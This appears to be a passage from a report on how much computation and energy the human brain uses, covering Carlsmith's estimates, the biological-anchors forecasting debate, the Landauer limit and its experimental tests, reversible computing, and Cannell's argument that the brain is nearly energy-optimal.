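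Carlsmith tries using an image classifier, EfficientNet-B2, as a stand-in for part of the visual cortex, the region that processes what we see. EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, using 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires two guesses. The middle estimate assumes that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, and that a classifier as reliable as human vision would need 100 times the computation. If the visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons, the whole brain needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other guesses give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

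Carlsmith admits that these inputs are largely made up, and that the exercise may be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Still, the estimates are weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

### Bounds from energy and comparisons of traffic

The energy method gives an upper bound on the brain's computation. At body temperature the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If every operation worth one FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain performs the equivalent of at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. An ordinary 8-bit operation erases eight bits because it turns two numbers into one. If the brain erased that many bits per operation, the bound would fall to about 10²¹ FLOP/s. If it erased about 500, as the multiplication circuits in today's chips do, the bound would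 be about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The condition about erasing bits is an assumption, since a computation can in principle erase very few. Carlsmith still thinks the ceiling probably holds, mainly because several physicists and computer scientists argued that biological tissue uses far more than the minimum energy for each useful step.

The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move data. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, estimated that the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. By these estimates, the chip has more bandwidth in both comparisons, so it may also have at least as much computing power, which would put the brain at or below the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

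The research group AI Impacts reached a higher figure by treating each synaptic event as one step through a network. Supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP per step on a standard test. At that ratio, the brain's 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second correspond to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Both comparisons assume that evolution balanced computation and communication much as chip designers do. That assumption is fragile. If a synapse stores about one byte, matching one brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, so a comparison by memory would put the brain's computing power thousands of times higher than a comparison by bandwidth does.

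### How sure Carlsmith is

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, and finds the arguments for lower estimates within it more persuasive than those for higher ones. For example, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often follows only about ten underlying variables, so modelling each neuron separately may be unnecessary.

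Older estimates by other authors mostly fall between 10¹² and 10¹⁷, but their agreement is weak support because nearly all of them count synaptic events and would share any error in that approach. The experts were not a representative sample either, and Carlsmith suspects the selection favoured people who expected low numbers.

The underlying science is also limited. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

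### Emulating a brain is a different target

Some estimates are much higher, but many of them are for a different quantity. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to emulate a brain, which means reproducing its internal workings in software at a chosen level of detail. According to Carlsmith, their estimate is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons and 10²⁵ FLOP/s for a model that includes the chemistry of the cells' metabolism. Most participants in a workshop on emulation expected the necessary level of detail to lie between these two. The pair's estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules.

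People who want to emulate a brain need this detail because they want a copy that works for the same reasons as the original, even if nobody understands those reasons. Matching a brain's performance only requires producing the right output for each input, by any method. An accurate emulation would presumably perform the brain's tasks too, so the computation it needs is one upper estimate of what those tasks require, but it could be far too high.

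Computers show how large the excess can be. A V100 has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and assumed one FLOP per transistor per cycle would estimate that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Similarly, an actual transistor-by-transistor simulation of an old microprocessor ran at a thousandth of the original's speed on a computer with a clock a thousand times faster.

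Much of the gap between Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and the lower emulation figure of 10¹⁸ comes from counting time steps instead of events. A simulation that updates 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times a second performs 10¹⁸ updates a second, even without any of the biological detail that Carlsmith leaves out.

### The dispute over biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that we might learn little about AI even from a perfect count of the brain's operations. He was objecting to the best-known use of such estimates, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, then calculated when developers would be able to afford it. Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

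Yudkowsky called the approach a trick that never works. He argued that evolution and human engineers search for intelligent designs in different ways, and that the resulting machines use computation differently. A machine might need far more computation than a brain if its designers have poor methods, or far less if they have a new idea. He saw nothing in the forecast that connected the brain's operation count to the progress of research. Estimates also vary enormously with the choice of anchor. By his reckoning, Cotra's training requirement was ten trillion times the single brain's worth of computation that earlier forecasters had used.

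Defenders replied that Cotra was trying to bound the answer, not pinpoint it. If a brain-sized amount of computation is enough, a better method can only bring the date forward, so the forecast remains useful as a soft upper limit. This argument holds only if engineers can find software roughly as good as the brain's, which Yudkowsky disputes.

Christiano gave Carlsmith a different reason to take estimates of the brain's computation seriously. The brain probably performs some tasks about as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. No machine could do those tasks with much less computation than the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

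The forecast's record so far is inconclusive. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that Cotra's central date was about twenty years too late, mainly because of an error about software. Cotra had expected training methods to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Hardware also grew faster than she expected, so effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. With the corrected rates, an updated version of the model gives 2030. No new approach to AI had overturned the calculation, though Yudkowsky had thought one probably would. The choice of anchor mattered little, since dropping all but the most plausible one barely changed the result.

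That last finding supports the anchor less than it seems to, because an accurate date is weak evidence for an anchor that hardly affects it. Errors in the anchor also matter much more when forecasting cost than when forecasting a date. When effective computation grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of 100 shifts the date by about two years. The same error in the FLOP/s needed to run a model makes the computing cost of a workday wrong by a factor of 100.

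### Comparing the brain with a running model

Models that do some office work now exist, so a forecaster can check the anchor against them. Epoch AI takes 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, or 8.3 per second. It estimates that GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Keeping pace with a person's thoughts therefore takes

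> 8.3 tokens per second × 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token ≈ 10¹² to 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s

This is 200 to 1,200 times below 10¹⁵. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, so the FLOP per token is a guess, but an open model gives a similar result. Kimi K2.6 needs 64 billion FLOP per token, excluding attention, or 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at the same pace.

A model's token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, however. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which is 800,000 to 8 million over eight hours. Working at a person's speed would therefore take 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, only 6 to 360 times less than the brain estimate of 10¹⁵. These figures count the arithmetic actually done, as Carlsmith's do. At 10% utilisation, the operator would need chips capable of ten times as many FLOP/s, and at the high end the model's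 advantage over the brain estimate would disappear.

The tasks that GPT-5 can do therefore require less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a forecaster can't use the brain's figure as a minimum for all human work. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, at least 300 times fewer than the brain has synapses. But when it runs at the pace of human thought, it uses each parameter about eight times a second, while an average synapse receives at most one spike a second.

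The comparison favors the model, because the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s also supports abilities that the token count doesn't measure, such as learning on the job. A person's synapses change during the working day, while GPT-5's parameters stay fixed. If a model learned from its work by the standard training method, its computation would roughly double, which would close little of the gap. But nobody knows whether that method would be enough for a model to learn as people do.

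Vision and movement probably don't explain the gap either. The cerebellum, which is important for controlling movement, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, but it has only a tenth of the brain's mass, uses less than a tenth of its energy and may have a similarly small share of its synapses. The visual cortex has perhaps 1–10% of the brain's neurons. Leaving out both regions would lower a synapse-based estimate somewhat, but not by a factor of hundreds.

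The computation needed for skills that GPT-5 lacked is harder to estimate. Epoch AI notes that people could do many tasks that the models of the time failed at, no matter how much computation the models used. These skills might need only better training, at the same FLOP per token, or they might need much larger models. If they need larger models, the rest of human work could require FLOP/s much closer to the brain estimate than GPT-5's figures suggest.

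## Calculate the least energy physics allows

The least energy that computing needs follows from a link between information and heat. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For equally likely states, it equals k times the natural logarithm of their number, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Temperatures in kelvins are counted from absolute zero, so a warm room is at about 300 K.

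Consider a memory that holds one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain Q/T of entropy when they absorb an amount of heat Q, so

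> Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, kT ln 2, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At body temperature, 310 K, it is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Rolf Landauer proposed this limit in 1961. It applies whenever an operation loses information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a 0 could have come from any of the three. A NOT gate loses no information, because its input is always the opposite of its output. The figure of kT ln 2 assumes that the memory's two states are alike. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with two states of unequal size, in which erasing a bit could take less work than kT ln 2.

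### Tests in the laboratory

For fifty years nobody could test the limit, because the heat was too small to measure. Physicists then learned to calculate the heat from a particle's movements and the forces on it. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe the first such test, whose results appeared in 2012. They held a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre wide, in water with a laser that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second. The bead could rest at either spot, which made it a one-bit memory. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser so that the bead could cross over, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead to one side, and turned the laser up again. Slower erasures released less heat. Counting only the runs in which the bead ended on the correct side, they extrapolated an average of 0.72 kT for unlimited time, close to the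 theoretical limit of 0.693 kT.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) completely erased a bit in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*. A camera tracked a fluorescent particle, and electrodes pushed it every 10 milliseconds as if it sat in one of two valleys. Erasing the bit took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier between the valleys in the same way but didn't push the particle to either side, so it still had two possible states at the end. That took only about 0.05 kT, so almost all of the work of erasure came from reducing two states to one.

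Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, ran a faster test using a tiny vibrating beam to store the bit. They erased it 2,000 times without a failure, using an average of 0.702 kT per erasure. When they shortened the procedure to a tenth of a second, it still used only 10% more energy than the limit.

These figures include only the work done on the particle or beam. In the first experiment, the laser put out at least 15 milliwatts, or 0.6 joules over a 40-second erasure, about 10²⁰ times the Landauer limit.

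Ordinary computer memory can't reach the limit even with unlimited time. DRAM, the main memory of most computers, stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) built a cell whose electrons they could count one by one, and found that erasing it always released more heat than the limit. The excess grew as they made erasure more reliable. A capacitor connected to a wire has only one resting state, unlike a bead that can rest in either of two valleys. When the transistor between the capacitor and the wire switches on, charge flows towards that state and its stored energy turns into heat. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same problem in most circuits made of transistors and capacitors.

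### The brain's ceiling

Carlsmith's upper bound for the brain, 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, is the brain's power use of 20 watts divided by Landauer's limit at body temperature. Carlsmith discussed this number with David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert accepted it as a rough first ceiling but thought that a rigorous version would need a large research project. Landauer's formula describes a single drop in entropy, but the brain constantly takes in new information while it computes, so its total entropy hardly changes. Its bits also depend on one another, and its parts are not all at the same temperature.

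Wolpert also expected the number to be far above the computation the brain actually does, because a neuron uses elaborate machinery to send a single bit along its fibre. He had found that ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, use only about a hundred times the minimum energy. He expected neurons to be much less efficient than that, but did not know by how much.

The same calculation for a chip shows how loose such a ceiling can be. An H100 at 700 watts could erase at most 2.4 × 10²³ bits per second, but it performs at most 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Even if each operation erases 500 bits, the ceiling is about 500,000 times higher than the number of bits the chip erases. The brain's ceiling of 7 × 10²¹ bits per second is likewise a poor estimate of its useful computation. It can only rule out higher rates of erasure.

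### Reliability

A working computer needs more than kT ln 2 per step, first of all because its switches must hold their states against random thermal motion. Let E be the height of the energy barrier between 0 and 1. The chance that thermal motion carries the switch over the barrier is about e^(−E/kT). *Power dissipation in spintronic devices* turns this around to give the barrier needed for an error probability p:

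> E = kT ln(1/p)

According to Ho and colleagues, the H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. If each transistor has one chance to fail in each cycle, the chip has 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances to fail every second. Limiting it to one error a second requires an energy barrier of 46 kT, and limiting it to one error a year requires 64 kT. The error rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so about 40% more energy makes the chip thirty million times more reliable.

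In principle, the switch need not lose this energy. Jun and colleagues erased a bit using only 0.71 kT, despite a barrier of 13 kT, by lowering and raising the barrier gradually. Ordinary chips switch abruptly and turn the energy into heat. *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) puts the minimum for a practical switch at about 2kT ln(1/p), twice the height of the barrier. *Comments on "sub-KBT micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate"* (2016) puts the minimum at 70 to 100 kT for voltage-controlled gates.

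Neural networks tolerate some errors, so a designer might accept a less reliable chip to save energy, but the saving is limited. Keeping errors to one in a million still requires an energy barrier of 14 kT. *Beyond Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relations* (2021) calculates that abrupt switching takes at least 2.8 kT per bit of information, even when the output is almost random.

### Speed

Erasing a bit quickly takes more work than erasing it slowly. For devices with strong friction, such as the bead in water, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, give the least average work as

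> W = kT × (ln 2 + B ÷ τ)

Here τ is the time taken, and B is roughly the time the particle would need to drift from one state to the other by thermal motion alone. In the first bead experiment B was about 8 seconds, so erasing the bit in 10 seconds took about 1.5 kT, twice the limit.

A vibrating beam has less friction, but the memory warmed up when Barros and colleagues erased its bit in less than about 2 milliseconds, because the heat had no time to escape. With very little friction, the minimum rises from kT ln 2 to kT, and the measured work was higher still. They used machine learning to find better ways of moving the barrier, which cut the work of one fast erasure by three quarters. A transistor switches in about 100 picoseconds, a billion times faster than the tenth of a second in the earlier beam experiment. Smaller devices also settle faster, so a forecaster can't apply the bead's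 or the beam's value of B to a chip.

### Distance

Sending a bit along a wire means changing the wire's voltage, which takes energy in proportion to its length:

> E = ½ × C × V²

C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues put C at about 2 picofarads per centimetre and note that it has barely changed in one or two decades, because making wires thinner hardly reduces it. A millimetre of wire at 0.65 volts therefore takes 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or ten million kT.

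A lower voltage would reduce the energy, but a transistor needs enough voltage to make its on and off currents clearly different. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) gives the minimum voltage as (kT/q) × ln r, where q is the charge of an electron and r is the ratio of the on current to the off current. For a ratio of 100,000, this is about 0.3 volts, and charging the millimetre of wire still takes two million kT. Unlike the Landauer limit, this minimum energy depends on the technology. A different kind of switch, or a signal that didn't have to charge a wire, might avoid much of it.

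| At 300 K | Joules | Multiples of kT |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit very slowly | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.7 |
| Barrier for one error a year on an H100 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 64 |
| Changing the voltage of 1 mm of wire | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10 million |
| Sending one bit across a present chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 145 million |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.2 billion |

The last two rows are figures Ho and colleagues collected for modern hardware. In MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, said that 75–90% of the energy goes into wires. Language models move a lot of data. At 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit, reading Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights once takes 20 joules. Batching spreads that energy over many requests.

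### Why a colder chip gains little

The limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling a chip from 300 K to 4.2 K, the temperature of liquid helium, cuts it by a factor of 71. But a refrigerator must then pump the heat back up to room temperature. Even an ideal one needs this much work to remove an amount of heat Q:

> work = Q × (T_room ÷ T_cold − 1)

If a cold chip uses energy Q and gives it off as heat, that energy plus the work of an ideal refrigerator comes to Q × T_room ÷ T_cold. When Q is the cold chip's minimum, k × T_cold × ln 2, the cold temperature cancels and the total is k × T_room × ln 2, the same as the minimum at room temperature. Real refrigerators need more work than this. In *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, Frank (2019) therefore defines the T in k × T × ln 2 as the temperature of the place where the heat ends up. A colder chip would lower the total minimum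 only if its surroundings were cold too.

In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) moved a tiny magnetic whirl back and forth between two positions in a superconductor at 4.2 K. Each cycle took as little as 1.6 × 10⁻²² joules of work, four times the Landauer limit at that temperature. Including the energy an ideal refrigerator would use, the total would be 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, four times the limit at room temperature. Cooling can still save energy in other ways, such as by reducing the current that leaks through transistors when they are off.

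### Computing without erasing

In 1949 John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release about kT of heat. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must release heat (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*). In 1973 Charles Bennett worked out how a general-purpose computer could run without losing information.

Such a machine needs gates whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again undoes the operation. A long computation with such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use the energy that the gates save. Bennett's solution is to copy the answer into blank memory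 and then run the computation backwards, which returns the intermediate memory to its blank state and leaves only the input and the answer. This takes roughly twice as many steps and requires extra memory.

Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that this saves no energy if the machine will be used again, because its user must erase the old input and all the intermediate results. Bennett's method seems to answer most of this objection, because running the computation backwards undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them. The input and the answer must still be erased eventually, but for a language model they are small compared with the computation. A token takes up a few bytes, and Kimi K2.6 performs 64 billion operations to produce one.

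Noise sets a minimum that is harder to avoid. Reilly and Lloyd point out that every error adds a random bit, which the machine must erase to correct the error. With an error probability of p per step, this takes about kT × p ln(1/p) of energy per step. That is only 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ kT at one error in 10¹⁵ steps, but it is never zero while errors remain possible.

Keeping the information is only half of the task, because the circuit must also avoid wasting energy when it switches. An ordinary chip connects a wire straight to its supply voltage, and the sudden current loses ½CV² as heat. A reversible chip would raise the voltage gradually over a time t. The current is then CV/t, and a wire and switch with resistance R turn this much energy into heat:

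> heat = (CV ÷ t)² × R × t = (RC ÷ t) × CV²

An operation that takes ten times as long gives off a tenth of the heat. The supply must also take the charge back gradually and store its energy for the next operation. Slowing down eventually stops helping, because transistors leak current constantly and a slower operation leaks for longer. Frank and Edwards find that efficiency is best when leakage makes up half of the power.

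Running this slowly raises the hardware cost of each computation. For an owner of GB200 chips, electricity is about 8% of the cost, so a computation that costs $1 takes 92 cents of hardware and 8 cents of electricity. On a chip with the same price that ran ten times slower, the same computation would take $9.20 of hardware and save about 7 cents of electricity. Reversible computing can lower the cost of a workday only if the chips are much cheaper or do more in parallel. Frank and Edwards argue that they could do more in parallel, because chips that release less heat could keep more of their transistors working at once and stack them in more layers.

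### What to count

Comparisons of energy efficiency depend on what they include. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) expresses the Landauer limit as 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 K, then shows how to exceed it in theory. Copying data into memory that is already blank loses no information, so with enough time the copying can use almost no energy, and the number of bits per joule has no upper limit. Counting the energy needed to blank the memory, or requiring the machine to reuse its own memory, restores the limit.

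Their practical example compares two small language models, one of which predicts text better but took more energy to train. The gain is 0.1 bits per joule on a billion tokens of test text, and would be 0.2 on two billion tokens with the same models and energy. Such figures are meaningful only if both systems are measured on the same test and within the same boundary.

A power comparison between the brain and a chip should count supporting systems for both or for neither. The brain uses 20 watts, but the body that feeds and cools it uses about 100. An H100 uses 700 watts by itself and up to 1,500 with its share of the server and data centre. The chip uses 35 times as much power as the brain without supporting systems, and 15 times as much with them. Comparing the brain alone with the chip and its supporting systems raises the ratio to 75.

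### Limits from quantum mechanics

Hans Bremermann in the 1960s and Seth Lloyd in 2000 derived far larger limits from how fast a physical system can change its state. Reilly and Lloyd give the modern form:

> number of operations ≤ 2Et ÷ πħ

E is the system's energy, t is the time, and ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A one-kilogram computer could perform 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all its mass counted as energy.

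This quantum limit depends on the energy a computer holds, which it doesn't have to use up. Each joule held in the working parts would allow 6 × 10³³ operations per second, whereas a joule spent on erasing bits at room temperature can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ of them. Present computers run far below the quantum limit because each of their gates moves millions of electrons. Any machine that erases bits would run short of power or overheat long before it approached the limit.

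## Judge how close the brain comes to the physical limit

The brain's useful computation is probably far below its Landauer ceiling of 7 × 10²¹ erased bits a second. One reason, which the physicist Jess Riedel gives in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), is that most of what produces entropy in a brain, such as the upkeep of its cells, has nothing to do with computing. To estimate how far below the ceiling the brain is, a forecaster first needs to know how it uses its 20 watts.

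### Where the 20 watts go

*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the brain's power slightly lower, at about 17 watts. Nearly all of it comes from glucose, which cells use to make ATP, the molecule that fuels most of their work. In grey matter, which contains the neurons' bodies and synapses, about 70% of the energy goes to signalling. Synaptic transmission takes 49% and spikes take 9%, while the rest goes to recycling transmitter chemicals and moving calcium. Another 20% keeps neurons electrically charged and ready to fire, and 11% maintains the cells. In white matter, which carries signals over long distances, signalling takes only 18%.

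These shares come from physiological recordings combined with models, and they vary between studies. For rodents, *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) assigned 47% of the energy to spikes and 34% to their effects on the receiving neurons.

Jamadar and colleagues found that a goal-directed task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, or roughly one watt. The other 95% supports activity that continues at rest, such as consolidating memories and regulating the body. In Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), the neuroscientist Jordan Theriault speculates that most of this baseline goes to predicting what the body will need next. Some of the baseline also helps with tasks. According to Jamadar and colleagues, a brain with much sparser background activity would be slow to start on a new one. A forecaster who counts only the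 extra watt for a day's work, because the brain would have used the rest anyway, leaves out this contribution.

Evolution seems to have favoured energy efficiency over speed. Zahid Padamsey, another neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that neurons would transmit the most information at about 250 spikes a second, but would transmit the most per ATP molecule at fewer than 10. The article gives their actual average as 4 a second, above Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1. When a spike arrives, a synapse releases its transmitter only about 20% of the time. This is evidence that the brain uses its neurons economically, but the neurons themselves could still be far from the physical limit.

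### Computing and communicating

*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) divides the brain's energy use by function. It counts a neuron's work in combining its inputs as computation, and the spikes it sends and the transmitter it releases as communication. It leaves out the energy that cells lose as heat when they convert glucose into ATP. By this count, computation in the cortex uses about 0.1 watts and long-distance communication about 3.5 watts. More than 80% of the brain's 20 watts is in neither category.

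They then compared the bits a neuron processes per joule with the physical maximum, at kT ln 2 per bit, and found that neurons fall short by a factor of about 10⁸. The cortex has about 2 × 10¹⁰ neurons, so 0.1 watts gives each one 5 × 10⁻¹² joules a second, enough to erase 1.7 × 10⁹ bits at the physical limit. A 10⁸ shortfall therefore implies that each neuron processes roughly 17 bits a second. Including each neuron's share of the 3.5 watts would raise the shortfall to about 4 × 10⁹.

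The result depends heavily on what counts as computation. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998% of the energy use to communication and predicted that one aspect of computation runs close to the physical limit. In the 2021 figures, communication accounts for 97% of the energy used by the two combined, so computation's share is more than a thousand times larger than in 2014.

In a commentary on the 2021 paper, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian contrasted the brain's 20 watts with the 80 watts of the computer he wrote it on. Chips also spend most of their energy on moving data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. The brain's ratio of 35 is much smaller. A synapse stores its strength where it acts on a signal,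 so the brain doesn't have to fetch it. Most of the brain's connections are also short.

### Cannell's case for a nearly optimal brain

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, reached a very different conclusion from much the same biology. In a summary in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, an online thread that invited people to test the argument, Cannell claims the brain is near the best combination of size, speed, heat and energy that a practical 10-watt computer could have. Cannell excludes reversible computers because they would be too large, slow and sensitive to noise.

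Cannell adds up the minimum energy the brain's parts need, starting from the energy needed to handle a bit reliably and quickly. Cannell puts that energy at up to one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), which is about 39 kT, more than fifty times the Landauer limit.

Cannell next treats a wire as a chain of devices, each about a nanometre long, that must each spend roughly this energy to pass a bit along. The brain has about a million kilometres of nerve fibre, or 10¹⁸ nanometres. If each stretch of fibre carries 10 bits a second, the minimum is

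> 10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules ≈ 1 watt

The remaining step is to treat a synapse as an analogue multiplier, which represents a number by an amount of charge instead of a string of bits. Random variation in a flow of N charged particles is about √N, so the relative error is about 1/√N. Eight-bit precision, or one part in 256, therefore takes about 256² ≈ 65,000 particles. At a tenth of an electronvolt each, that is about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per synaptic event. Cannell estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, so its synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

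Wires and synapses together need one to two watts. On these figures, the brain uses only about ten times the minimum power for a machine with the same wiring and number of synapses.

### Which steps hold

The starting value is reasonable for ordinary chips, which switch abruptly, but the experiment by Jun and colleagues showed that it isn't a law of physics.

A similar rule for wires gives 10⁻¹³ joules per bit for a millimetre of wire, close to the 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ that follows from Ho and colleagues' figures for chips. But it doesn't apply to every wire. One reader pointed to 10-gigabit Ethernet, which sends data over 100 metres of copper using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit per millimetre, 20 to 50 times less than Cannell's value. Light can carry signals with even less energy, but Cannell objects that optical parts are too large to replace the short wires that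 make up most of a chip or a brain.

The synapse estimate is weaker. A critic in the prize thread pointed out that each synaptic event involves about 10,000 transmitter molecules, plus thousands of ions that the cell must pump back across its membrane. All these movements are irreversible, so the critic could not see how the brain could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the thermodynamic limit. Cannell answered that an analogue device needs many particles to be precise, and that a synapse also stores a value and adjusts it during learning. The critic replied that this didn't explain why the work requires so many particles.

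The dispute is largely about the assumed eight bits of precision, because the minimum energy grows with the square of the number of levels a synapse must distinguish. Olin-Ammentorp estimates 4.7 bits per synapse. At that precision, a synapse needs only about 700 particles per event, and the minimum power for all synapses falls a hundredfold, to between 0.001 and 0.01 watts. Cannell argues that artificial networks need about eight bits to store a value built up from many small, noisy corrections, even if four are enough to use it. That argument applies to storage, but the energy estimate assumes eight-bit precision in every event. The low release rate makes such precision unlikely. If a synapse with a single release site responds to one spike in five, the standard deviation of its response is twice the average response.

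There is an even larger gap between imitating the brain's synapses and reproducing its thinking. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out that Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms, not how much computation the brain performs or how efficiently. Cannell's calculation likewise gives the energy needed to imitate a synapse, which would tell us the energy needed for thinking only if thinking required all those synaptic events at that precision. Another critic compared the brain to a logic gate from the 1980s, whose design may need all the energy it uses, even though a modern gate does the same job with far less.

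Cannell replied that how well the brain uses its synapses is a software question, just as a chip's rated speed doesn't depend on how well a programmer uses the chip. Cannell also took the success of artificial neural networks as evidence that the brain's methods are good. That success shows that networks of simple units can do a great deal, but other methods might still need fewer operations.

Only a conditional part of Cannell's argument holds up. If a conventional machine copied the brain's wiring and sent signals along it at the same rate, it could probably reduce energy use only about tenfold. The brain is much further from the physical limit if the standard is one erased bit per synaptic event. At Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ events a second, the brain uses 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules on each, or 10⁷ to 10⁸ times the Landauer limit. Nobody knows the minimum energy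 needed for a day of human-level thinking.

### How much room is left above the brain

Cannell used the brain's efficiency to argue against a sudden leap from human-level to far more capable AI. If chips reach the brain's efficiency only when they are close to their own limits, hardware will have little room to improve by the time AI matches people. If the brain is a million times less efficient than a practical machine could be, hardware could keep improving for decades after that.

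Several readers accepted most of Cannell's technical claims but thought they had little bearing on how capable AI could become. A limit on efficiency caps the work done per watt, but it doesn't cap the size of the machine. A machine no more efficient than a brain could still be many times larger and have better cooling, because it wouldn't need to be portable.

Energy is also cheap compared with human labour. One reader considered a server that matched a person but used 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than the reader's local minimum wage. Cannell replied that the world produced less than 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million such servers. A thousandfold gap in efficiency therefore matters more for how many AI workers the world could run than for the electricity cost of each one.

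### Energy per synaptic event

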